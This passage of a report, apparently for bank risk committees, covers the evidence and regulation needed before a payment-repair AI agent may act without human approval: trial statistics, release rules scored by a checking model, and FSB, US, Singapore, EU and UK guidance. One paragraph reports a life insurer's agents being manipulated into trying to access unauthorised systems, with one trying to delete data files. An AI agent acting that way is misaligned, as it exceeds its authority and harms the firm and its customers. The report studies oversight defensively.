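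With no errors in 500 independent cases, the bank could be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 0.6%. With no errors in 104 effective cases, it could only be confident that the rate is below roughly 2.8%. To get as much information as 773 independent payments provide, the bank would need about 3,700 payments, or nearly two months' work.

The trial is more informative if it covers more counterparties. If the bank takes five payments from each of 100 counterparties, the 500 payments are equivalent to about 278 independent ones. The bank can estimate the correlation from its own records, although an agent that has made only a few errors provides little data for the estimate. Until it has more data, the bank could report the number of counterparties next to the number of payments, so that nobody treats 500 payments across 25 suppliers as 500 independent tests.

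Dependence between cases makes the estimated error rate less certain, and a low catch rate makes it too low because some errors go uncounted. A bank that corrects for only one of these problems can still let a bad agent act without human approval.

### What changes after promotion

Even if the agent's error rate in the trial really is 0.5%, that figure describes its performance with the payments, software and controls in place at the time. Hsu and colleagues list the removal of a critical control among the changes that ordinarily void a claim about an agent's reliability. The clerk's approval is arguably such a control, so the bank needs new evidence of how the agent performs without it.

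**The case mix can change.** The Chinese lender let its AI make every loan decision from 2021 to mid-2023, then brought loan officers back. Chen and colleagues explain that regulators had capped the lender's interest rates, so the AI could no longer offset high risks with higher rates. Competition was also pushing the lender towards a broader set of small businesses, where information that is hard to put into a database probably mattered more. A good record with the old borrowers was no longer enough. The hypothetical bank could face a similar change if it won a client that pays suppliers in ten new countries.

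**Payment volume can grow once supervision ends.** The clerk's working hours limit how many payments the supervised agent can handle. Without that limit, the bank might send it 10,000 payments a month instead of 2,000. At a 1% error rate, it would make 100 wrong repairs instead of 20. If the agent starts repeating one mistake, five times as many payments could go wrong before anyone notices.

**An agent that learns from corrections may become less accurate without supervision.** In Weber and Taneja's system, the agent uses human corrections as examples for its next outputs. If a bank builds its agent this way, some of the agent's accuracy under supervision comes from the clerk's recent corrections. Once the agent can act without approval, it receives far fewer corrections, and its examples may become outdated as suppliers change banks.

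**The model can change.** The old record doesn't cover a new version, and seeded errors modelled on the old version's mistakes may not resemble the new version's. The bank would have to repeat at least part of the trial.

**People can change their behaviour in response to the agent.** Honest customers may take less care with their payment instructions if the bank fixes mistakes instantly. Fraudsters may look for a channel where no person checks the payments. Srivastava points out that the number of attempts at misuse depends on the system and its controls, so a test result holds only for the version and the amount of effort tested. A clean fraud record under supervision may partly reflect a clerk's presence deterring attempts. Processing more ordinary payments won't show how the agent would handle such attempts, so the bank needs to have people test it deliberately before promotion and to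 keep checking afterwards.

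## Can a bank release only the cases the agent handles reliably?

With *selective release*, a bank can let an agent act without human approval on only part of a task category. A checking model, usually a second AI model, scores each of the agent's answers. High-scoring answers go out without human review, and a person handles the rest. An agent that makes too many mistakes overall may still be accurate enough on the high-scoring cases.

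Suppose the hypothetical payment-repair agent gets 80 of its 2,000 monthly repairs wrong. That is 4%, four times the bank's 1% tolerance. The bank releases the 1,200 repairs that the checking model scores highly without review, and the clerk reviews the other 800. Six of the released repairs are wrong, an error rate of 0.5%, which is within the tolerance. The clerk's reviewing time falls from 100 hours a month to 40.

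The bank now has to show that this *released error rate* is low enough, but it also has to count the clerk's mistakes. The other 800 repairs contain 74 errors, and a clerk who catches half of them lets 37 through. With the six errors in the released repairs, that makes 43 wrong payments. The same clerk would let 40 through under full supervision. Selective release would add three wrong payments a month and save 60 hours, but either way the total would be at least twice the bank's tolerance of 20. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) sets out a theoretical model for choosing the score threshold based on both the errors left after human review and the cost of reviewing.

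### How to test a release rule

*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) presents a method for deciding which answers can go out without human review. A checking model scores each answer from 0 to 1 and gives feedback, which the answering model can use to revise its work. A release rule sets the score an answer needs and the number of rounds the AI gets to reach it. The first answer that reaches the score goes out. If none does within those rounds, a person does the task.

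A lower score or a higher round limit never reduces the share of tasks the AI completes. But the released error rate can rise or fall, because the extra answers may be worse or better than the earlier ones. The bank therefore needs experts to judge the answers that each rule would release:

1. Before the trial, the bank sets its tolerance, the risk it will accept of approving a bad rule, the candidate scores, the maximum number of rounds and the number of expert judgements.
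2. For each pilot task, software picks one of the candidate scores at random and runs the AI until an answer reaches it or the rounds run out.
3. If an answer reaches the score, an expert marks it right or wrong. If none does, the bank still records the task, so that it knows how often people would have to step in.
4. The trial stops after the planned number of expert judgements.
5. For every combination of score and round limit, the bank calculates how likely it would be to see so few errors if the rule's true error rate were exactly at the tolerance.
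6. The bank approves the rules for which this probability is small enough, after correcting for the number of rules.
7. It uses the approved rule that releases the largest share of tasks. If no rule passes, the AI releases nothing.

Step 5 uses the same binomial formula as the exact confidence interval for accuracy. If experts judged R answers that a rule would release and found B errors, the formula is P(Bin(R, α) ≤ B), where α is the tolerance. This is the probability of finding B or fewer errors if the true error rate were α. With 120 answers, one error and a 5% tolerance, this probability is 1.6%.

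That would be strong evidence for a single rule, but the bank is testing 30, one for each combination of three scores and ten round limits, and a bad rule could easily pass by luck. Cho and Sun divide the accepted risk among the rules, giving more to those with the highest round limit because they release the most cases. With a total risk of 10%, each ten-round rule starts with a cutoff of 1.1%, so the rule with one error in 120 fails. The test starts with the rule that has the strongest evidence and stops at the first failure. After each pass, the cutoffs for the remaining rules loosen slightly.

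Step 2 has to choose the score at random because different scores can release different answers to the same task. For example, an answer might reach 0.90 in the second round, and a revised answer might reach 1.00 in the fifth. An expert's judgement of the first answer can't be assumed to hold for the second. One judgement can cover several round limits, however, because an answer that first passes in round four is the one that every limit of four or more would release.

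The method guarantees that:

P(b ≤ α × r) ≥ 1 − δ

Here r is the share of all tasks that the chosen rule releases, and b is the share of all tasks that it releases with a wrong answer, so the error rate among released tasks is b / r. The accepted risk is δ. With δ at 10%, at least 90% of trials would end either with a rule whose true error rate among released tasks is within the tolerance or with no rule. This holds for any number of expert judgements, and the bank doesn't need to know how either AI model works.

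### The financial question-answering study

Cho and Sun tested the method on MultiHiertt, a public set of questions about the text and tables in companies' financial reports. One question is how fast a business segment's service sales grew in the year its product sales were highest. In each of ten rounds, a small OpenAI model answered every question and a stronger model checked the answers. The final dataset had 8,495 questions with ten answers each.

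On the 7,495 calibration questions, accuracy rose from 53.60% in the first round to 78.31% in the second and 88.65% in the tenth. Releasing every answer after ten rounds would have produced an error rate of 11.35%, more than twice the 5% tolerance. The researchers tested 30 rules, each combining a score of 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00 with a number of rounds from one to ten. They ran 30 trials for each number of expert judgements, then applied the chosen rules to the remaining 1,000 questions.

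| Expert judgements | Average share of questions released | Released error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.50% | 1.20% |
| 2,000 | 11.45% | 1.19% |
| 3,000 | 17.50% | 1.20% |
| 4,000 | 21.67% | 1.20% |
| 5,000 | 24.17% | 1.20% |

The average is misleading because it makes the AI appear to take on more work gradually. With 1,000 expert judgements, 27 of the 30 trials approved nothing. The other three approved the same rule, which releases an answer once it gets a perfect score of 1.00 within ten rounds. With 5,000 judgements, 29 of the 30 trials chose that rule, and it released 25% of the questions every time. The extra judgements gave the researchers enough evidence to use the AI but didn't improve it.

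The 1.20% error rate comes from three wrong answers among 250 released questions, so the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 3.5%. The whole interval is below 5%, but the hypothetical bank couldn't approve this rule because it tolerates only 1%.

Experts spent most of their effort on rules that failed. Many more answers reach 0.90 or 0.95 than reach 1.00, so only about 12% of the judgements concerned 1.00, the score that succeeded. In a trial with 1,000 judgements, that is about 120 answers, and one error among them would block the rule.

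A bank that had committed to this one rule beforehand could have approved it, with the same tolerance and risk, after 132 judged answers with at most three errors. If the rule's true error rate is 1.2%, it would pass about 92% of the time. The trial would take about 530 questions, since only a quarter of them produce an answer for the expert to judge. Choosing the right rule in advance is difficult, but a small pilot could suggest one, as long as the bank then tests it on fresh cases.

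Cho and Sun also ran the method on 1,676 hard questions, most of which need at least three calculation steps. At a 5% tolerance, no trial approved any rule, even with 800 expert judgements. On the calibration questions, only 1.48% of the answers released by the strictest rule, which required a perfect score, were wrong, but the trial was too small for that rule to be approved. Approval required at least 88 judged answers with no errors among them. Even if the software had used all 1,476 calibration questions, it would have assigned about 492 to this rule, and about 90 of those would have passed.

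At a 10% tolerance, 43 answers without an error were enough. With 600 judgements, the rule passed in 14 of 30 trials, and the average share released was 6.77%. With 800 judgements, it passed in 22 of 30, and the average share was 10.63%. None of the released answers to the held-out questions were wrong.

### Why repeated high scores are not enough

Cho and Sun tested six rules on the same 1,000 questions. Under each rule, a bank would trust an answer once the checking model had given several high scores in a row, which might let it avoid the expert judgements.

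| Score needed | Rounds in a row | Share released | Released error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3 | 86.90% | 8.17% |
| 0.90 | 5 | 81.60% | 6.74% |
| 0.95 | 3 | 82.10% | 7.43% |
| 0.95 | 5 | 76.90% | 5.72% |
| 1.00 | 3 | 1.30% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 5 | 0.10% | 0% |

The first four rules released most of the questions but had error rates above the 5% tolerance, although 5.72% is close enough that the true rate could be just under 5%. The last two released 13 questions and one question, all answered correctly, but 13 answers are too few to rule out an error rate as high as 20%.

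Repetition adds little evidence because the checking model often sees much the same answer each time. If it misses that a figure comes from the wrong year, it will probably miss it again. Different models also share mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges provided about as much evidence as 2.2 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result, with ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Asking one model five times probably provides even less evidence than asking different models.

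Releasing an answer after one high score causes a different problem, because a wrong answer gets a new chance to score high in every round. If that chance is 1% per round, it is almost 10% over ten rounds. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) compares this to p-hacking, where researchers keep analysing data until something looks significant. The paper's method compares each new score with past scores of wrong answers, and releases an answer only after enough evidence has built up over several rounds.

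On the hard financial questions, 13.46% of the answers that reached a score of 0.90 in the first round were wrong, compared with 24.68% of those that first reached it later. But only two of the 238 answers that first got a perfect score after the first round were wrong. The perfect-score rule also waits for one high score, and the reason to trust it is that experts judged the answers it released.

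The checking model's scores also have to separate good answers from bad ones. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, found that a small AI model gave only 13 different scores across 10,705 answers. If a bank finds one cutoff too lenient, the next one available may release almost nothing. A scorer trained on the model's internal activity worked much better, but a bank can't use one if its vendor hides the model's internals.

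### The cost of a narrow margin

The number of expert judgements a bank needs depends mainly on the margin, Δ, which is the gap between the rule's true error rate and the tolerance. In a sample of n released answers, the observed error rate typically differs from the true one by about √(α(1 − α) / n). To tell the true rate from the tolerance, the bank needs this sampling error to be small compared with Δ. The number of judgements therefore grows in proportion to 1 / Δ², so halving the margin roughly quadruples it.

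Cho and Sun checked this with simulated AI systems that could all release the same share of tasks but made different numbers of errors. The tolerance was 10%, and they wanted at least a 90% chance of choosing a rule that released 90% of tasks. That took 600 expert judgements with a margin of five percentage points and 16,300, about 27 times as many, with a margin of one point. With 2,000 judgements, the method reached the target 95.6% of the time at a margin of three points but only 20.5% of the time at one point.

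The hypothetical bank's margin is at most one percentage point, because its tolerance is 1%. If the released error rate is 0.5%, the bank needs about 2,500 judged repairs for a 90% chance of approving a single rule at 95% confidence, which takes about two months at 1,200 releases a month. If the released error rate is 0.75%, it needs about 12,000, which takes about ten months. Improving the agent could take less work than collecting more evidence.

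A bank can't replace the experts by running its AI more times, even though millions of runs cost little. Cho and Sun prove this by imagining two situations. In both, the AI always gives the same answer and the checking model always approves it, but the error rate is safely below the tolerance in one and just above it in the other. The bank can't tell from the AI's output which situation it is in, because the two differ only in what an expert would say about the answers. The inverse-square requirement for expert reviews therefore applies to any method that offers the same guarantees, even one that carefully selects which answers the experts see.

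More AI runs do help the bank estimate the share of tasks each rule would release, which it can do without knowing whether the answers are right. The extra runs can matter when two safe rules release similar shares. In another simulation, the method needed 300 judgements to choose reliably between rules that released 90% and 85% of tasks, and 5,100 when the shares were 90% and 89%.

### When the guarantee fails

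**The AI has to stay the same.** A trial result covers only the configuration the bank tested, which here includes the checking model. Updating that model can change which answers get high scores, even if the agent hasn't changed.

The binomial test requires tasks to be independent of each other, although rounds within one task can be dependent. A trial with many payments to the same supplier would overstate the evidence, because the test counts each task separately.

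**A release rule looks safer than it is if the experts miss errors.** In the financial study, the "expert" judgements came from a corrected answer key, a review by another AI model and, for unclear cases, the researcher. That review changed more than half of the 84,950 labels, almost always from wrong to right. So the study is good evidence about the statistics, but weak evidence about how well bank staff would judge cases.

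The researchers also dropped 377 questions because they couldn't determine the correct answer. If the AI had released those questions as often as the others and got half of them wrong, the released error rate would have been about 3.3% instead of 1.2%. That is still below 5%, but a bank should keep such cases in its trial.

**A release rule stays reliable only if the mix of cases stays the same.** *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested a rule on requests that included some outside the system's scope. When the share of out-of-scope requests rose from about 6% to 30%, only 75.3% of the answers released under the original rule were correct. Adjusting the rule for the new mix brought accuracy back to 93.5%, but the system then released answers to only 45.5% of requests.

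The checking model's confidence may not reveal such a change. In *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), every detector based on confidence missed a change in how common each type of case was, while a simple statistical test on the model's decisions caught it 95% to 99% of the time. The hypothetical bank could run a similar check by tracking what share of repairs involve names, country codes and bank codes. But if the agent becomes less accurate on the same kinds of payment, these shares may not change.

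**The test cases have to resemble real work.** Questions about published reports don't involve fraudsters, impatient customers or irreversible payments. The method also treats every error as equally bad. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) describes a related method that can limit any measure of harm that has a fixed maximum, so a bank could count a misdirected payment as far worse than a misspelled reference.

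### Related methods with different guarantees

*LEC* (2025) argues that strict guarantees like Cho and Sun's often hold back more answers than necessary, and limits the expected error rate instead. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a method of this kind controls the error rate on average over many possible calibration samples, but not necessarily for the one rule that a bank ends up using. In its experiments, methods that test the actual rule released more answers than an averaging method in 51 of 60 comparisons. A bank that deploys one rule should probably ask for a guarantee about that rule.

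*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes software that allows for changes in the AI or the mix of cases. It sends every low-scoring decision to an expert and randomly spot-checks high-scoring ones. The required score rises when a spot check finds an error and falls slightly when the expert finds one among the low-scoring decisions.

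This limits the share of the AI's errors that escape review, not the error rate among released cases. Suppose the hypothetical bank sets the limit at 25%. If the agent makes 80 errors a month, about 20 escape, which is what the bank tolerates. If the agent gets worse and makes 160, about 40 escape, but the method still meets its target. The guarantee is also weak when errors are rare. With 5% spot checks and ten errors a month, the bank would need at least 20 months to guarantee a result within ten percentage points of the target.

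The spot checks are still a good idea because nobody else looks at the released cases. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026) likewise recommends that, when an AI reviews alerts about possible matches with sanctions lists, people sample the alerts it dismisses rather than the ones it already passes to them.

### Selective release in finance

In *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding*, Khanmohammadi, Kaur and colleagues (2026), some of them at JPMorgan, measured what share of models' answers about financial charts and documents could be released with an error rate of at most 5%. When they applied one threshold to all five models, the share was close to zero. The most accurate model on the easiest test could release 49.6% of its answers with one scoring method but only 1.9% with another. These were fairly small open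 models, and stronger ones would probably do better. But the researchers picked the thresholds after seeing the results, so the figures are better than a bank could expect in practice.

No bank appears to have reported using Cho and Sun's method, which dates only from November 2026. Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026) built the closest example in live use, a customer-support system at T-Tech, which they describe in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*. They don't name the business the system serves, but T-Tech appears to be part of T-Technologies, the Russian group that IntelliNews (2025) describes as formerly Tinkoff Bank.

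At first, the T-Tech system proposed actions for human operators to accept or correct. The researchers trained a checking model on those decisions, then set the required score so that operators would accept a target share of the actions it let through, such as 90%. In live use, the system completed 45% of support sessions without an operator. In a test with about 15,500 customers in each group, operator time per customer fell from 227 seconds to 139, with no significant change in quality.

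The T-Tech researchers don't offer a guarantee like Cho and Sun's. The operators' decisions were also an imperfect measure of accuracy, because about 37% of rejections reflected an operator's preferences or optional steps rather than a clear mistake. Borovkov and colleagues limited the system to low-risk actions and kept human approval for irreversible account changes. Under those limits, the hypothetical agent could look up a missing bank code by itself, but a person would still have to release the payment.

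## What do regulators require before human approval is removed?

No financial regulator appears to require a specific accuracy rate, a set number of consecutive correct transactions or a committee vote before an AI agent can act without human approval. Regulators mostly ask institutions to match human oversight to the risk of the work, and let them decide what evidence is enough. Stricter rules apply to certain decisions about people, such as refusing someone a loan. Hardly any of those rules cover payment repair, so the hypothetical bank would have to set most of the conditions itself.

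### The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, gives the most detailed international advice on human approval. It published *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) as a draft on 10 June and in final form on 15 October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the final 12 practices. Four cover the whole organisation: strategy, accountability, risk management and adapting as the technology changes. The other eight cover individual uses of AI: risk assessment, choice of technology, data, explainability, performance, human oversight, cyber security and outside suppliers.

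The tenth practice, on human oversight, matters most for promotion. It asks an institution to fit its oversight to how important and risky a use of AI is, how independently the AI acts, how complex it is and how well people can explain its output. The June draft describes several forms this can take:

- **Human-in-the-loop:** a person approves every decision. The FSB suggests this where accuracy matters more than speed, as with a health insurance claim.
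- **Human-on-the-loop:** a person steps in periodically or when necessary, for example when the AI has low confidence in an answer.
- **Human-in-command:** people decide how much autonomy the AI gets, set its limits and manage its overall effects. The FSB has highly autonomous systems in mind here, including agents.
- **AI-in-the-loop:** software helps people supervise, for example by sending them alerts. Institutions may need this as they use AI for more things.

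The draft also lists kill switches, which let people stop or restrict the AI, and ways for customers to appeal its decisions. An institution can combine several of these measures. The hypothetical bank now has a human in the loop. After promotion, it would probably have a human on the loop for unusual payments and a kill switch for emergencies.

The FSB comes closest to a promotion rule. It suggests that institutions define triggers for moving between forms of oversight, based on performance metrics or user requests, but it doesn't specify which metrics or what level. The hypothetical bank could set its trigger at no more than three errors in a trial of 773 independently checked payments. But a bank that promoted its agent after ten clean approvals would also be following the FSB's suggestion, even though ten approvals are very little evidence of accuracy.

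The draft is more specific about what should follow a bad result. Poor performance may require the institution to update, rebuild or retire the system, while mild concern may call for more testing and closer monitoring. An institution can also add human oversight or restrict the AI to lower-risk work until the problem is fixed. The FSB wants people who did not design a system to monitor it after launch. That is a good reason for the hypothetical bank not to let the team that built the agent assess its performance.

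### When an agent has to ask

The FSB's final guidance is stricter on agents than the draft. Firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, a Reuters report published by CNA. The FSB also says more intensive oversight is critical in higher-risk uses. It attributed the changes to feedback on the draft, growing interest from financial institutions and the distinct risks of agents.

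One of the FSB's case studies shows why a bank might want such triggers. According to DIGIT, a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to access systems the agents weren't authorised to use. One agent tried to delete data files. An accuracy score on ordinary insurance work wouldn't have revealed these problems.

The June draft gives examples of controls for agents that carry out financial transactions, especially with customers' money. An institution can require one or two people to approve transactions above a certain value. It can also deny the agent direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to execute each transaction. Under this second control, the hypothetical agent could not be promoted, because it could correct a payment but never release one. The FSB offers both controls as examples, so the bank could choose the value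 limit instead.

Suppose the hypothetical bank requires approval for repaired payments above $10,000, and 400 of its 2,000 monthly repairs are above that amount. The clerk spends three minutes on each, or 20 hours a month. The other 1,600 go out without approval. If 1% of those are wrong, the bank misdirects 16 payments a month and loses at most $160,000 a month on average, even if it recovers none of the money. This figure is more useful to a risk committee than 99% accuracy, because the committee can compare it with what the bank can afford to lose.

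A value limit alone isn't enough, since a fraudster who learns it can send several smaller payments. In its response to the draft, JPMorgan Chase recommends that institutions also consider an action's consequences, whether anyone can reverse it, how sensitive it is and whom it affects outside the firm. They can then prohibit some actions, require approval from one or two people for others, and put extra controls on the rest. The repair agent might be free to correct a misspelled reference, need approval to change the receiving bank's country, and be barred from editing a payment that the fraud team has put on hold.

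The best triggers can be checked by software without relying on the agent's judgement. For example, software can always read the amount of a payment and compare the old bank code with the new one. A trigger based on low confidence works only if the agent is unsure when it is wrong, and it may be very confident in a plausible but incorrect bank code.

### Agents are not employees

In June, the FSB suggested adapting human resources controls so that institutions treat AI agents as "synthetic employees". In October, it replaced this with a warning that "AI agents do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). JPMorgan Chase had also objected to comparing agents to employees. It wanted firms to focus on tracing an agent's actions and making someone accountable for them, regardless of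 how much those controls have in common with the ones for staff.

Comparing agents with employees, as the Cloud Security Alliance does in its four levels from Intern to Principal, can mislead a bank about when to give an agent more autonomy. A clerk who has carefully repaired a thousand payments will probably notice if the next one is bizarre and ask someone about it. A manager can't assume that an agent with the same record would do either.

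An agent's abilities can also change more suddenly than an employee's usually do. According to PYMNTS, the final report warns that an agent's actions and capabilities can change, "especially if they gain access to new tools or receive new prompts". If the hypothetical bank gives its agent a new database of bank codes, it should test the agent again, even if the model is the same.

### Does the approval have to mean anything?

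The FSB draft describes oversight as meaningful, rather than box-ticking, when people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. A bank therefore can't satisfy the advice just by having someone click "approve". The draft recommends checking whether reviewers are effective and investigating those who always approve the agent's recommendations without changes. The clerk who catches 20% of the errors would fail such a check, but the bank would need to seed errors or do something similar to find out.

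The FSB also suggests rewarding reviewers for the quality of their decisions, to prevent over-reliance on AI. The evidence is weaker here, since judging loan officers on loan quality didn't keep them alert at the Chinese small-business lender. A bank can try this, but it should measure the catch rate before and after.

Some regulators doubt that a person in the loop is the main safeguard. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB thought it was more important to retain overall accountability. Similarly, under the FSB draft, the institution and the people in charge remain accountable even if machines do most of the monitoring.

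This leaves room to remove human approval, since a bank can hold a named manager accountable for an agent that acts without prior approval. But accountability works mostly after the fact. It gives the manager a reason to test the agent properly and may decide who has to compensate the customer, but it won't stop a payment already on its way to the wrong bank.

### Should the guidance be binding?

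The FSB's practices are voluntary. The draft calls them a "menu", and the FSB says it doesn't intend to create an international standard or impose a prescriptive approach. It still strongly encourages boards and senior managers to refer to them. It expects more from large, complex institutions and those that use AI in critical functions, and less from small firms with low-risk uses. Institutions that follow the practices must still meet their obligations under local law.

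JPMorgan Chase favors this approach. It argues that one set of controls can't suit all agents because they differ too much in capabilities, access and potential for harm, and that many ways of governing them are still new. It would prefer regulators to give examples rather than set fixed technical requirements. It also says human review has practical limits, particularly when several agents work together. It thinks periodic spot checks may be enough for lower-risk systems, while higher-risk ones may need more continuous oversight.

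Better Markets, a US nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, is much more critical of the guidance. It told the FSB that firms with a commercial reason to move fast would choose for themselves which of its options to follow, so the guidance could end up validating whatever they were already doing. Better Markets wants a strong presumption against full autonomy for agents that handle customers' money or make legally important decisions about consumers. An institution could overcome the presumption only with a compelling, documented justification and suitable controls.

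Better Markets also asked for a named senior person to be accountable for every high-risk use, without being able to pass that responsibility to a vendor. It wants institutions to reassess an AI system whenever it does something outside its documented scope. It complained that nearly all the case studies in the draft were success stories, and the only exception it found was a bank that declined to deploy an underperforming model. It suggested adding a case in which an institution rolled back an agent's autonomy after an incident, which would help anyone writing a demotion rule.

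JPMorgan is right that a single number would work badly. A 99% requirement would be too strict for misspelled references and far too lax for misdirected payments. But a regulator could give Better Markets what it wants without a single number, by requiring every institution to write down its error tolerance before the trial, show that the evidence supports it and explain how it checked the reviewer. For irreversible payments, this seems better than leaving the matter to each bank, because customers can't inspect the agent's record or protect themselves if it is weak.

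### The United States leaves agents out of its model guidance

For 15 years, American banks tested their models under SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011. It defines a model as a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. This definition easily covers a credit score, but it less clearly covers an agent that looks up a bank code and types it into a payment.

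SR 11-7 calls for three kinds of validation: examining whether the model's design makes sense, monitoring whether it keeps working as intended, and comparing its outputs with what actually happened. It also calls for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by informed, objective people who can find the model's weaknesses and have enough influence to get them fixed. It sets no minimum accuracy. It makes the board and senior management responsible for the overall framework but does not require a vote on each model.

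These tests would be quite demanding for the hypothetical agent. Someone outside the payments department would have to examine how the agent chooses a correction, and the bank would have to find out where a sample of repaired payments ended up. A record of the clerk's approvals wouldn't be enough, because it shows only what the clerk thought of the repairs.

American regulators issued revised guidance, SR 26-2, in April 2026. According to Better Markets, it explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Better Markets sees a widening gap between institutions' deployment of agents and regulators' supervision of them, and says the most consequential forms of AI receive the least coverage.

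The argument for flexibility is that rules written too early can lock in the wrong tests. Guidance that treated an agent like a credit model might produce extensive documentation of the underlying model but very little on the agent's tools and access rights, where much of the risk lies. Banks can still use the older tests without such guidance. JPMorgan says that starting with its existing risk frameworks and adapting them to agents has been most effective.

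Despite the exclusion, banks that use agents must still operate safely and soundly, manage the risks from their suppliers and follow consumer protection rules. In July 2025, for example, a student-loan lender paid $2.5 million to settle with the Massachusetts attorney general. Better Markets reports that the lender's AI underwriting model produced discriminatory outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants because it used default rates at applicants' colleges as an input.

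That settlement came after the harm, though. It shows that a lender can be liable for its AI, but not how many payments a bank should check before letting an agent act without human approval. So Better Markets is right that there is a gap in the guidance on testing, even if there is none in liability.

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, chairs the FSB committee responsible for the consultation (GFMA, 2026). American banks therefore have international advice on agents from her committee, while US guidance on models excludes agents.

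### Singapore asks how much a firm relies on the AI

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk management that cover AI agents. Institutions would assess each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. Removing human approval increases that reliance, so if the hypothetical bank stopped approving its agent's repairs, the agent would need a new assessment even if the software and the payments stayed the same.

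MAS also has a framework specifically for agents, called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). "Runtime" is the period when software is in use, rather than being built or tested. Controls are useful at this stage because, as JPMorgan Chase points out, an agent chooses its actions as it goes, so tests before launch may miss some of them. The bank recommends that software check each action before it takes effect, including whether it fits the agent's approved purpose and authority. If it doesn't, the software can block the action or send it to a person.

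For the hypothetical agent, this could be a separate program that checks every repaired payment against the value limit and the list of changes that need approval. The program would work even if the agent misunderstood its instructions, but it couldn't detect a wrong bank code on a small payment if the code was valid and the repair broke none of the rules.

### Credit and insurance decisions in the European Union

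The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it assesses the creditworthiness of individuals, or if it assesses risk or sets prices for life and health insurance. It exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The high-risk list doesn't include loans to companies or payment repair.

Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. The institution using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't require a person to approve every credit score, although it does require two people to confirm certain biometric identifications before anyone acts on them.

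The Act also requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no figure. The provider must declare the level in the instructions. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

Data-protection law is stricter about decisions that nobody reviews. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A lender can automate such a decision if automation is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the customer explicitly consents. If the lender relies on a contract or consent, it must let the customer ask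 for a person to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

A lender can't necessarily avoid this by putting a person at the end of the process. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court ruled that a German credit agency made an automated decision when it produced a credit score, if the lender drew strongly on that score in deciding whether to offer a contract. An AI loan agent whose recommendations people nearly always accept could raise the same problem, even if it is officially supervised.

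### Senior managers in the United Kingdom

Britain relaxed its version of the GDPR rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets organisations automate more of their significant decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They still have to tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so a reviewer who clicks "approve" without reading may not count as meaningful involvement.

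British financial regulators also hold individual executives responsible. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager has defined responsibilities, and regulators can take action against one who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. The regime doesn't define reasonable steps for an AI agent. But a manager might struggle to defend letting the hypothetical agent act without approval after 100 repairs if nobody had measured what share of errors the clerk checking them caught.

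This gives the manager a personal reason to ask for better evidence, which a voluntary list of practices does not. It could also make some managers too cautious, because they may be questioned about a wrong payment that an agent released alone but are unlikely to be asked about errors that a tired clerk approved.

### Which work stays under human review?

| Task category | What people must do or be able to do | Source | Binding? |
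|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring individuals for credit in the EU | Oversee the system, override it and stop it | AI Act | Yes, once the duties apply |
| Pricing life and health insurance for individuals in the EU | The same | AI Act | Yes, once the duties apply |
| Refusing an individual a loan by software alone in the EU | Usually, review the case if the customer asks | GDPR | Yes |
| Other automated decisions with significant effects on individuals in the UK | Intervene if the customer asks | Data-protection law | Yes |
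| Transactions above a set value, especially with customers' money | Approve before execution, sometimes with two people | FSB draft | No |
| High-risk actions, or actions outside the agent's original scope | Approve at set checkpoints | FSB draft | No |

The binding rules in the table mostly give people the power to intervene or the right to a review. They don't require someone to approve each action in advance. The FSB suggests advance approval, but institutions can decide where to require it.

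Under these rules, the hypothetical bank could probably let its agent release small, routine repairs alone, provided that it had set clear triggers for asking a person and named someone accountable. A lender would have less freedom with an agent that refuses loans to individuals. The strictest rules on human review protect people from unfair decisions such as these, even though a customer can contest a refused loan and may still get the money. A payment to the wrong account may never be recovered, but a bank that wants to protect people from irreversible mistakes has to write most of the rules itself.

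## What should a risk committee decide before it signs?

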